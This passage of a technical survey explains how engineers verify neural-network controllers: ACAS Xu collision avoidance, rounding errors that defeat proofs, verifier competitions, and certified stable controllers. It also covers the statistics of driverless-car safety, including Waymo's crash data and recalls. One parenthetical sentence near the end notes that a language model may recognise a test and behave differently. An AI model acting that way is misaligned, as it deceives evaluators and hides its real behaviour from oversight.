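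To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. Whenever they found a collision, they replayed it with the original networks and no rounding.

The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one encounter, a fast intruder came up behind an ownship that was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks turned the ownship back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder passed directly behind the ownship. At that point the angle given to the network jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the aircraft have hardly moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

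They then tried to find the same faults by random simulation. A batch of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude contained 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were also changing altitude relative to each other, the average was 0.07, so a single batch would most likely have contained none. In 150 million of these simulations, the fastest ownship to collide was flying at 343 feet a second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet a second.

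The random encounters covered the whole permitted range of speeds and angles evenly, which real traffic does not, so these collisions don't show how dangerous the prototype would have been in service. Bak and Tran cite an earlier simulation study that allowed for sensor and control errors and estimated the chance of a near-collision at about 1 in 10,000. Engineers often judge such systems by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without them. A system can do well on that measure and still steer some aircraft into collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

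Bak and Tran also proved safety for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies to the version with rounded inputs, so a manufacturer relying on it would have to build the rounding into the product. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet a second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in 0.4 seconds, between checks. Bak and Tran say that standard methods could extend the analysis to the times in between.

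### Proofs and rounding errors

Even a proof about a single run of a network can fail, because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A network adds thousands of numbers, in an order that depends on the software and the chip. Reluplex also makes rounding errors, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues added regular checks on the accumulated error, but acknowledged that these did not guarantee correct results.

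In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that floating-point errors can invalidate a proof. They studied image classifiers rather than ACAS Xu, using a verifier called MIPVerify. They adjusted an image's brightness until the verifier could only just prove that no small change to the pixels would alter the classification. Then they looked for a change within the permitted size that did alter it when the network ran on an actual processor. They tried 64 images on five versions of the software that runs the network, and found such a change in 82 of the 320 combinations.

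Jia and Rinard deliberately chose borderline images, so 82 in 320 is not the rate at which proofs fail in ordinary use. It does show that someone trying to defeat a "verified" network may be able to. They warn that proving a slightly stronger property than necessary is not a guaranteed fix unless the verifier accounts for the rounding. It would have to do so for the particular software and hardware that will run the network. Alternatively, designers can restrict the network to numbers coarse enough that rounding errors cannot change the result.

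### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. The competition ranked seven tools in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and thirteen in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Alpha-beta-CROWN won both times. It calculates bounds for many groups of inputs at once on a graphics processor and splits only the groups that remain undecided (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*).

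ACAS Xu is still one of the benchmarks, with 186 questions and a limit of 116 seconds for each. Reluplex needed 50 hours for one of these questions. In the main part of the 2026 competition, alpha-beta-CROWN answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, although some of the questions about it concern a change to a single pixel.

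The competition also provides some figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, which Littlewood and Strigini found missing in 2011. Ladner and colleagues count answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck had none, alpha-beta-CROWN had one and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. An unfinished tool called Agate had 955, which its developer blames partly on a last-minute bug. The true numbers may be higher, since the organisers usually discover a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample.

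Rounding complicates even this count. Earlier rules allowed a counterexample to miss the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be marked correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it meets the specification exactly when the organisers run the network on their reference software. Eventually, the organisers want each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

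Most of the competition's questions are still about a single run of a network. Faster tools make closed-loop proofs more practical, but someone must still model the aircraft and its surroundings.

### What aviation authorities accept

Developers of conventional flight software show that each part of the code meets a written requirement. They cannot do this for a neural network, because no single learned number corresponds to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with an approach it calls learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and test the trained network on data they kept out of training. They must also show that it will perform well on new inputs and tolerate small disturbances. Formal verification can support some of these claims, but EASA does not require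 a proof covering every input.

The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE have a joint committee for machine learning in aviation. Its planned standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE) also concentrates on the development process.

In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a report on formal methods for learning assurance. Collins also contributed a VNN-COMP benchmark based on networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Ladner and colleagues list three kinds of property for it: the estimate should not change much when sensor readings are slightly off, should move in the right direction as the readings shift, and should stay within an expected range under given conditions.

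Properties like these may be enough for a maintenance estimate, which a mechanic can question before the next flight. There is no time to question a collision-avoidance network's advisories in this way, and good training data and proofs about single advisories might not have revealed that the ACAS Xu prototype could turn an aircraft into an intruder's path. The evidence for such a system therefore has to cover the aircraft's motion, or the design has to include a runtime guard, a simpler component that overrides the network when the aircraft is about to leave a safe region.

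## Small learned controllers proved stable

Engineers had finished the ACAS Xu networks before anyone tried to prove anything about them. For simpler plants, such as a pendulum or a simulated drone, researchers now train a neural-network controller and a Lyapunov function together, so that the controller comes with a proof of stability. These plants have two to ten state variables, which are the numbers, such as angles and speeds, that describe a plant at one moment.

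### Why sampled states are not enough

Suppose a plant and its controller together take the state from x to 0.5x + x³ at each step. The target is 0, and the proposed Lyapunov function is V = x². At x = 0 the state stays where it is. At x = 0.5 the next state is 0.375, so V falls from 0.25 to 0.14, and it falls by the same amount from x = −0.5. All three checks pass, but x = 0.8 leads to 0.91, then 1.21, 2.40 and 15.0, so V grows at every step.

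Each step multiplies V by (0.5 + x²)², which is below 1 only when |x| is below about 0.707. The state x converges to 0 if it starts inside that range and moves away from 0 if it starts beyond it. This range is the plant's region of attraction, the set of starting states from which it reaches its target.

A few more samples would have exposed this failure, but a grid with 100 values for each of ten state variables has 10²⁰ points. Simple algebra settled the example, but a neural network's formula can have thousands of terms.

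### Training a controller together with its proof

According to *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), Chang and colleagues popularised the idea of learning a controller and a Lyapunov function jointly. Most later methods follow a similar loop:

1. Train one network as the controller and another as V, with a penalty at every sampled state where V is not positive or does not fall.
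2. Search for counterexamples, which are states that break either condition.
3. Add them to the training data and train again.
4. When the search finds no more, run a verifier to prove that none exist.

The verifier must also rule out motions that leave the region it has checked. The usual solution is to choose a box of states and a level ρ. Li and colleagues' tutorial on the alpha-beta-CROWN verifier gives the condition for a plant that moves in steps. At every state in the box, either V is at least ρ, or the next state is still in the box and V has fallen by at least a fixed fraction κ. A plant that starts in the box with V below ρ then keeps V below ρ and approaches the target. In the example, |x| ≤ 0.7 is such a region, because V falls by at least 2% at each step.

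The loop often fails if it starts from a poor controller. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) added an earlier stage that trains on states from both inside and outside the estimated region of attraction. They tested the stages separately on a cart that balances a pole.

| Training | Runs that passed simulated trajectories | Runs with a proof |
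|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples only | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 100% | 0% |
| Both stages | 100% | 100% |

In the middle row, the cart might still have kept the pole up. The search found states where V rose, but V may have been the wrong function for a working controller, as the squared error was for the delayed governor. Without a valid V there was no proof of stability, and the simulations alone could not show whether the problem was the controller or the choice of V.

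*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) uses a different remedy. It trains networks on the verifier's own bounds, which makes the finished networks easier to verify. According to the tutorial, this made verification five times faster than training on counterexamples did for a drone that moves in a vertical plane.

### How the verifier bounds a whole region

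To prove that a quantity F is positive throughout a box, alpha-beta-CROWN looks for a linear function that lies below F everywhere in the box. A linear function is lowest at a corner, so its minimum is easy to find. If that minimum is positive, F is positive throughout the box.

In the example, each step brings a positive x closer to 0 by F = 0.5x − x³. Suppose we want to prove that F is positive for every x from 0.1 to 0.7. If we bound the two terms separately, 0.5x is at least 0.05 and x³ is at most 0.343, so we can only conclude that F is at least −0.293. We can still prove that F is positive by repeatedly halving the intervals where this method fails, which splits the range into eight intervals. A tighter bound uses the straight line that joins the values of x³ at 0.1 and 0.7, which is 0.57x − 0.056. Since x³ is never above this line within the range, F is at least 0.056 − 0.07x. This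 bound is smallest at x = 0.7, where it is 0.007, so it proves that F is positive without splitting the range.

A ReLU unit whose input may be positive or negative also lies between two lines. The upper line joins the unit's outputs at the ends of its input range, and the lower line is α times the input, for any α between 0 and 1. The verifier searches for the best α, which can make a split unnecessary. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) needed a split at x = 1 in the discussion of ACAS Xu. For x from 0 to 2, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs at least α(x − 1), so the network's output is at most x − α(x − 1), which is at most 2 − α. With α = 1, this bound is 1, the true maximum, without a split.

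For a larger network, the verifier starts at the output and works back through the layers, replacing each unit with one of its lines until only the inputs remain. This takes about as long as one backward pass in training. If the result is inconclusive, the verifier splits the box in half across either its longest side or the side that affects the bound most, then tries again on both halves. It can work on tens of thousands of boxes at once.

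Repeated halving cannot prove that F is positive throughout an interval that includes 0, because F equals 0 at that point. Verifiers therefore leave out a small zone around the target, which has to be dealt with separately. Li and colleagues choose the zone so that the plant cannot leave it after entering. They also report that two earlier methods, including Chang's, gave unsound guarantees. The controllers from those methods did not produce the output needed to hold the plant at its target, so the target was not a resting point. A check that leaves out the area around the target can miss this error.

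Proofs are harder for plants that move continuously, because the verifier has to multiply V's slope by the plant's velocity, and linear functions bound products poorly. For a standard oscillator with two state variables, Li and colleagues' proof took 4 seconds, while dReal, an older general-purpose solver, took almost 11 hours. Their proof for the cart and pole, with four variables, took 21 hours. For a drone with six variables, they proved only that it never leaves a certain region once inside it, and this took 58 hours. They had no proof for a drone with twelve variables. More than a million simulated flights of that drone all reached the target, but longer searches often still found states where V rose.

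### Hyperlyve

Verification is difficult partly because the verifier must bound V and the plant's motion together. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by building V from ReLU units, which makes it piecewise linear. The simplest example is V = |x|, which equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and has slope −1 for x < 0 and +1 for x > 0. If a plant moves with velocity −0.5x + x³, V changes at exactly that rate where x > 0, so the verifier only has to bound the plant's equation.

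With more variables, the pieces of V divide the state space into flat-sided regions. Hyperlyve finds one region, crosses each of its sides to find the neighbours, and continues until it has covered the box. It then makes three checks:

- V is zero at the target.
- V is positive at every other corner of every region. A flat function is lowest at a corner, so this covers the interiors as well.
- V falls throughout each region. Here Hyperlyve uses linear bounds and halving, as alpha-beta-CROWN does.

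Each region that fails gives a counterexample for the next round of training. For one early candidate, Hyperlyve returned 221 counterexamples in 12 seconds, while the other verifiers stopped after finding one.

Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with two other tools, Fossil and LyZNet, and with the two-stage method of 2025. The table gives the average time in seconds for successful runs, with a limit of one hour. The network columns show the number of units in each layer.

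| System | State variables | Controller | Lyapunov network | Hyperlyve | Fossil | LyZNet | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial equations, small box | 2 | none | 8, 8 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 225 | 410 |
| Polynomial equations, large box | 2 | none | 16, 16 | 19 | over limit | 175 | over limit |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 6, 6 | 8, 8 | 11 | 703 | 318 | 595 |
| Lorenz equations | 3 | none | 24, 24 | 43 | over limit | 251 | 425 |
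| Two-joint robot arm | 4 | 64, 64, 64, 64 | 14, 14, 14 | 3,194 | over limit | over limit | no usable proof |
| Epidemic in 3 linked groups | 3 | none | 8, 8, 8 | 7.0 | 2.6 | 150 | not run |
| Epidemic in 10 linked groups | 10 | none | 8, 8, 8 | 77 | over limit | not run | not run |

Only the pendulum and the arm have neural controllers, which other software had trained beforehand. The ten-variable system has no controller. The comparison is also uneven, because the tools used networks of different sizes and did not all certify the same set of states. However, Hyperlyve leaves out a much smaller zone around the target, a millionth of a unit in each direction, compared with roughly a hundredth for LyZNet.

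When the task was only to check a finished Lyapunov function, Hyperlyve took 143 seconds for the arm, while alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck both timed out. Vibecheck was slightly faster on the Lorenz equations.

Yarbrough and colleagues describe each system as stable throughout its box, but their checks alone do not prove this for every starting state. An arm at the edge of the permitted angles that is still swinging outwards must leave the box, and nobody has checked V outside it. In the polynomial system, dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂, if both variables start at 10, the corner of the smaller box, x₁ climbs to about 8,100 before it returns. The checks guarantee convergence only from states where V is below its lowest value on the edge of the box, so the guaranteed region can be much smaller than the box. The epidemic model avoids this problem because its variables are infected shares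 of a population, which cannot leave the range from 0 to 1.

### How hard the problem is in general

One bad state refutes a proposed Lyapunov function, and checking that state is quick. Nobody knows an equally short way to confirm every valid function. Computer scientists call problems of this type co-NP, and Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any co-NP problem. A method that was fast in every case would also quickly solve the puzzles behind Reluplex's difficulty.

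Their proof for the third check starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether a quadratic formula G reaches zero or more anywhere in a flat-sided region. They choose a V that has slope 1 along every axis there, and a plant whose velocities add up to G. V then changes at rate G, so it fails to decrease exactly where G is zero or more, and a fast way to do the check would also quickly solve the problem about G. Because V is so simple, the difficulty in this construction comes from the plant, and a smaller network would not remove it.

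Particular cases can be far easier. An ACAS Xu network has far too many on-off combinations to check one by one, but in 8 seconds Hyperlyve searched part of the input space and found only 39,835 regions. A network with 512 units and eight inputs had 6.4 million regions, which took 16 minutes to list. Neither result proves stability, which would also require checking the plant's motion in every region.

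### Contraction

A Lyapunov function of this kind applies to one fixed target, but a drone following a route has a moving target. For such tasks researchers use contraction, the property that any two motions of the controlled plant approach each other at a guaranteed exponential rate. If the planned route is one of the plant's possible motions, the drone converges to it.

This is a stricter requirement than stability. Under the rule x → 0.5x + x³, the starting points 0.60 and 0.65 both lead to 0. But after one step they become 0.516 and 0.600, so the gap first grows from 0.05 to 0.084. With the ordinary measure of distance, gaps are guaranteed to shrink only where |x| is below 0.408. Researchers therefore train a second network to define a distance measure that varies with the state, and look for one under which every gap shrinks.

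In *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, Davydov (2025) certified a pendulum controller with two layers of 16 units, for angles up to 160 degrees from upright. The motor could supply up to four times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal.

In March 2026, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov applied the method to a drone model with ten state variables in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*. They trained and certified a controller with two layers of 32 units in under 11 minutes on a desktop computer. The contraction condition involves a table of 100 numbers, each known only to lie within some range. Testing every combination of highest and lowest values would take more than 10³⁰ checks, but a theorem from 1994 reduces the number to 1,024.

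The guarantee applies only while the motions stay inside the certified region, and Harapanahalli and colleagues did not prove that they do. In simulation, some flights left the region and came back. It extends 10 units either way in position, but only 0.39 radians in roll and pitch. By the simplest formula in the paper, a drone hovering in the middle of the region has a guarantee only if it starts within about 0.06 of its target, measured across all ten variables together. The true guaranteed set may be larger, but it is hard to compute. The proof also doesn't account for the limits a real drone would have on its control commands. In these respects, the 21-hour proof for the cart and pole covers more than the ten-variable result.

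### Models, disturbances and sensors

Each of these proofs applies to a particular model of the plant and a particular region, and any proof that allows for disturbances specifies which ones. In the example, suppose the real plant follows 0.5x + 1.2x³ instead of 0.5x + x³. The region of attraction then ends at |x| = 0.645, so the result proved for |x| ≤ 0.7 is false for the real plant. Dynamics missing from the model, which caused early adaptive controllers to fail, can also invalidate the result.

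Disturbances force a trade-off between the size of the guaranteed region and the size of the pushes the plant can withstand. If something can push x at each step, the plant is certain to stay within |x| ≤ 0.7 only if no push exceeds 0.007, but it will stay within the smaller region |x| ≤ 0.4 under pushes of up to 0.136. The tutorial gives a general version of this rule, which alpha-beta-CROWN can check. If V would otherwise fall by at least a fraction κ per step, and disturbances add at most ν to it, then V stays below ρ as long as ν ≤ κρ. The two-stage and Hyperlyve proofs include no disturbances.

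The model itself may be an approximation. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a benchmark that combines a drone's equations of motion with a small controller. Ladner and colleagues explain that a version in the 2026 competition replaces the equations with a small network trained to imitate the drone. This suits verifiers that handle only ReLU units, but a proof then applies to that network. Extending the proof to the drone would require a bound on the difference between the two.

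In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) consider plants whose equations engineers do not know. They assume that the equations combine known functions, such as x and x³, with unknown coefficients, which they estimate from recorded motions. If the recordings contain errors, the method requires V to fall for every set of coefficients that fits the data. The guarantee still depends on having the right list of functions and a correct limit on the errors.

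Most early proofs also assumed that the controller receives the plant's exact state. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) extends them to controllers that must estimate the state from sensor readings. The verifier must then track the estimation errors along with the true state, which doubles the number of variables.

### Certified controllers and controllers in use

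The papers on the two-stage method, Hyperlyve, contraction and learning from data report only simulations and numerical examples for their certified controllers. Uncertified learned controllers already run on physical machines, including one that raced drones at champion level in 2023.

The gap between the benchmarks and real machines is moderate in state variables for a single vehicle, but much wider in sensor input. Full convergence proofs for learned controllers of continuously moving plants have reached four variables, and a standard drone model has twelve. A certified controller typically receives a handful of exact numbers, while many robots work from camera images. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 values, and a verifier that repeatedly halves boxes of possible values cannot search 10,000 dimensions as it searches four.

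The certified networks are also small. The arm's controller has about 13,000 learned numbers and Hyperlyve's pendulum controller has 67, while the ACAS Xu networks have about 600,000 in total. Yarbrough and colleagues point out that some machines now have vision models and foundation models (large networks trained on broad data) in the control loop. They regard stability proofs as one of several layers of safety for such machines.

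Designers can narrow the gap by dividing the work. A large vision network estimates where the drone is, and a small certified controller uses the estimate to steer. The stability proof covers the small controller as long as the error in the estimate stays within the proof's bound. That condition still needs evidence, which for a network that reads camera images will probably come from testing.

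## Driverless cars and the statistics of miles driven

Nobody can yet prove that a controller steering by camera through city traffic is safe, so makers of driverless cars rely heavily on miles driven as evidence. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, whereas the X-15's adaptive controller flew for about 13 hours. The strength of the safety claim that such a record can support depends mostly on how rare the harm is.

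### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same unknown chance p of a fatal crash in every mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If some value of p makes this chance less than 5%, we can reject that value with 95% confidence. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%, the largest value we cannot reject is

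p ≈ 3/n.

A thousand trials without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A car with a higher failure rate would produce such a record at most one time in twenty. The probability that the car is better than the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on what we knew about the car beforehand.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. The US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers, a driverless fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating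 the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths, or about 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

A hundred cars would take 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called the 400-year figure silly, since 100,000 cars driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would need only 14 years. He is right that the time depends on the size of the fleet. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, while Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week when it published its results for 170 million miles.

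Aviation's target is much harder to test. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, of operation without a failure. At 25 miles an hour, there is about one death per 3.7 million hours of human driving, so showing that a driverless car matches human drivers takes about 270 times fewer test hours.

### The limits of testing

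Two papers from 1993 showed that testing alone cannot establish the reliability that aviation demands. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy until it first failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

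In the other paper, Littlewood and Strigini explain why such a strict target is reasonable. Even if a critical system fails only once per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

Repairing each fault found in testing and extrapolating the improvement would still take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. But if the trends continued, finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program.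 After a repair, testers need another long failure-free run before they can trust the program as much as before.

### Evidence from before the road test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no information about a car except its miles. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) proposed a Bayesian alternative in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, which updates an assessor's initial belief with evidence. Before any road testing, the assessor states how confident they are that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief.

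For a record without deaths, the worst case is a car that is either exactly 100 times safer than a human driver or very slightly more dangerous. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car is the safer one starts with odds of 9 to 1, and needs odds of 19 to 1 to be 95% confident. The clean record must therefore be 19/9, or about 2.1, times as likely with the safer car as with the more dangerous one. It reaches that ratio after 69 million miles without a death.

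| Confidence before road testing | Miles without a death to match human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles is thus about what this method requires of someone who starts out evenly divided. A strong prior belief greatly reduces the driving required, as long as nobody dies. By the same formula, a single death raises the third figure from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The worst case then includes a nearly perfect car, which would almost never have a fatal crash, so the death is strong evidence against the assessor's initial belief.

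The initial confidence also needs support. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. In an exchange that Jones quotes, Strigini wrote that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one can have before it.

### Waymo's results

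Waymo publishes its crash data for five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares this data with police-reported crashes involving human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, it gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where Waymo cars drive most. It also adjusts the human figure for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report to the police. Waymo's figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

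| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag inflated | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals here are calculated as if the human crash rate were exact, which changes them little because that rate is based on billions of miles of driving.

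The improvement varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For crashes that injured pedestrians, the figures were 93 and 7. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, from 169 to 88. These include crashes in which a human driver hits a Waymo from behind, which the Waymo can do less to prevent.

Most of this evidence comes from Waymo. Its researchers developed the method, although they published it in a peer-reviewed journal. Federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, and the company releases enough data for others to repeat the calculations. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property damage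 claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) provides a check without mileage figures by examining the mix of crash types among driverless cars from all companies that report to the federal government. If a fleet avoids intersection crashes especially well, these should make up a smaller share of its crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The paper finds that its results agree in direction with those of the mileage studies, though a mix of crash types cannot show how often crashes happen.

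Waymo's cars sometimes drive without passengers, which leaves nobody inside to injure, but this cannot explain most of the difference in injury crashes. The difference is about as large for crashes that set off an airbag, and Waymo's airbags inflate even when the car is empty. A more important limit is that the human figures include drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo has done better than the average of actual driving in these areas, but the comparison does not show how much safer it is than a sober, attentive driver.

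### Deaths, freeways and snow

At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. By the rule of three, this is roughly the distance at which a record with no deaths begins to be evidence of a lower death rate. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare death rates, so it reports deaths together with serious injuries. The combined result is strong, but it cannot establish a 95% reduction in deaths, because deaths are only a small part of the combined total for human drivers.

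The comparison also covers only the places where the cars have driven. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that Waymo's cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo says that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall and that it does not yet have enough freeway miles for a separate analysis.

### Software updates and new cities

The 271.3 million miles combine many versions of the software. Waymo explains that dividing them by version would leave too few miles for each. But if an update changes how the car drives, miles driven by the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

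The rule of three gives the number of miles each software version would need to drive to establish its own safety record. Human drivers on comparable roads have about 0.21 crashes with serious injuries or deaths per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash, which takes three and a half weeks at 4 million miles a week. For deaths alone, it would need 275 million miles without one, or about 16 months. A company that updates its software more often than every 16 months never collects enough evidence about deaths for any one version.

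Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an old version's driving record can help show that a new version is safe. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the assessor who began 90% confident. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. The requirement can be higher because the assessor now has only a comparison with the old version, instead of direct confidence in the new one's design. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

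Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, worked through an example of a smaller change, from winter to summer in the same city. Their assessor was 90% sure that summer was no more dangerous. Even with that confidence, a thousand driving situations handled without failure in winter could replace only about 120 in summer, and further winter evidence added less and less. They left software updates for future work.

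### Faults that every car shares

One tired human driver does not make others tired, but driverless cars running the same software can all make the same mistake in the same situation. A million miles driven by such a fleet may therefore amount to far fewer than a million independent trials. Suppose a fleet has been through ten citywide power cuts that put out the traffic lights, all without a crash. Thousands of cars may have taken part, but if the software either copes with a given power cut or does not, there have been only ten trials. At 95% confidence, ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure chance of up to 26% at the next power cut.

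Rare faults are also hard to find one at a time. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. At 4 million miles a week and 25 miles an hour, Waymo's fleet accumulates about 950 years of driving each year, so any one such fault would cause an error about every five years. If the software had a thousand of these faults, the fleet would have almost 200 failures a year. Nearly all of them would be new, and repairing the fault behind each one would hardly change the total.

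Recent recalls have involved faults shared by many cars. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms in Atlanta and Austin. The remedy was new software, which Waymo said it had fully deployed by 17 November. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, began examining on 6 November 2026 whether the remedy had worked. NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents had happened after the software was in place. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

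In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, calling its robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department acted because three cars had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic.

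Days later Waymo issued two more recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane fault, for which it was still developing a remedy.

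These recalls are consistent with the 82% reduction in injury crashes. A car can be much safer than human drivers overall and still pass school buses when it should stop. But the school-bus fault could not have shown up in crash statistics until a car hit someone, and the freeway faults arose on roads that are not part of the comparison. Regulators and companies therefore need records of dangerous behaviour as well as of crashes.

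Those records must also distinguish one kind of failure from another. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that can intervene when a car's planned movement is unsafe. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. Salako and Muhammad found that records that do not separate these failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

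### Simulation, staged release and safety cases

Companies also test their software in simulation, where they can create situations that a fleet seldom meets and repeat them for every new version. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

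These results support the claim that Waymo's cars will prevent deaths, on which the road record is still thin. However, they cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they cannot reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause. They also depend on how realistically the simulated cars and people behave. Salako and Muhammad cite an argument that scenario testing still needs a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop and how much risk remains. (With language models there is a further difficulty, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently.)

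Releasing driverless cars in stages limits the harm while evidence builds up. In a new city, Waymo first drives with a specialist in the car, then without one but with only employees as passengers, and later carries the public. In Houston and Dallas, it carried riders from a waiting list for about six months before opening the service to everyone in August 2026.

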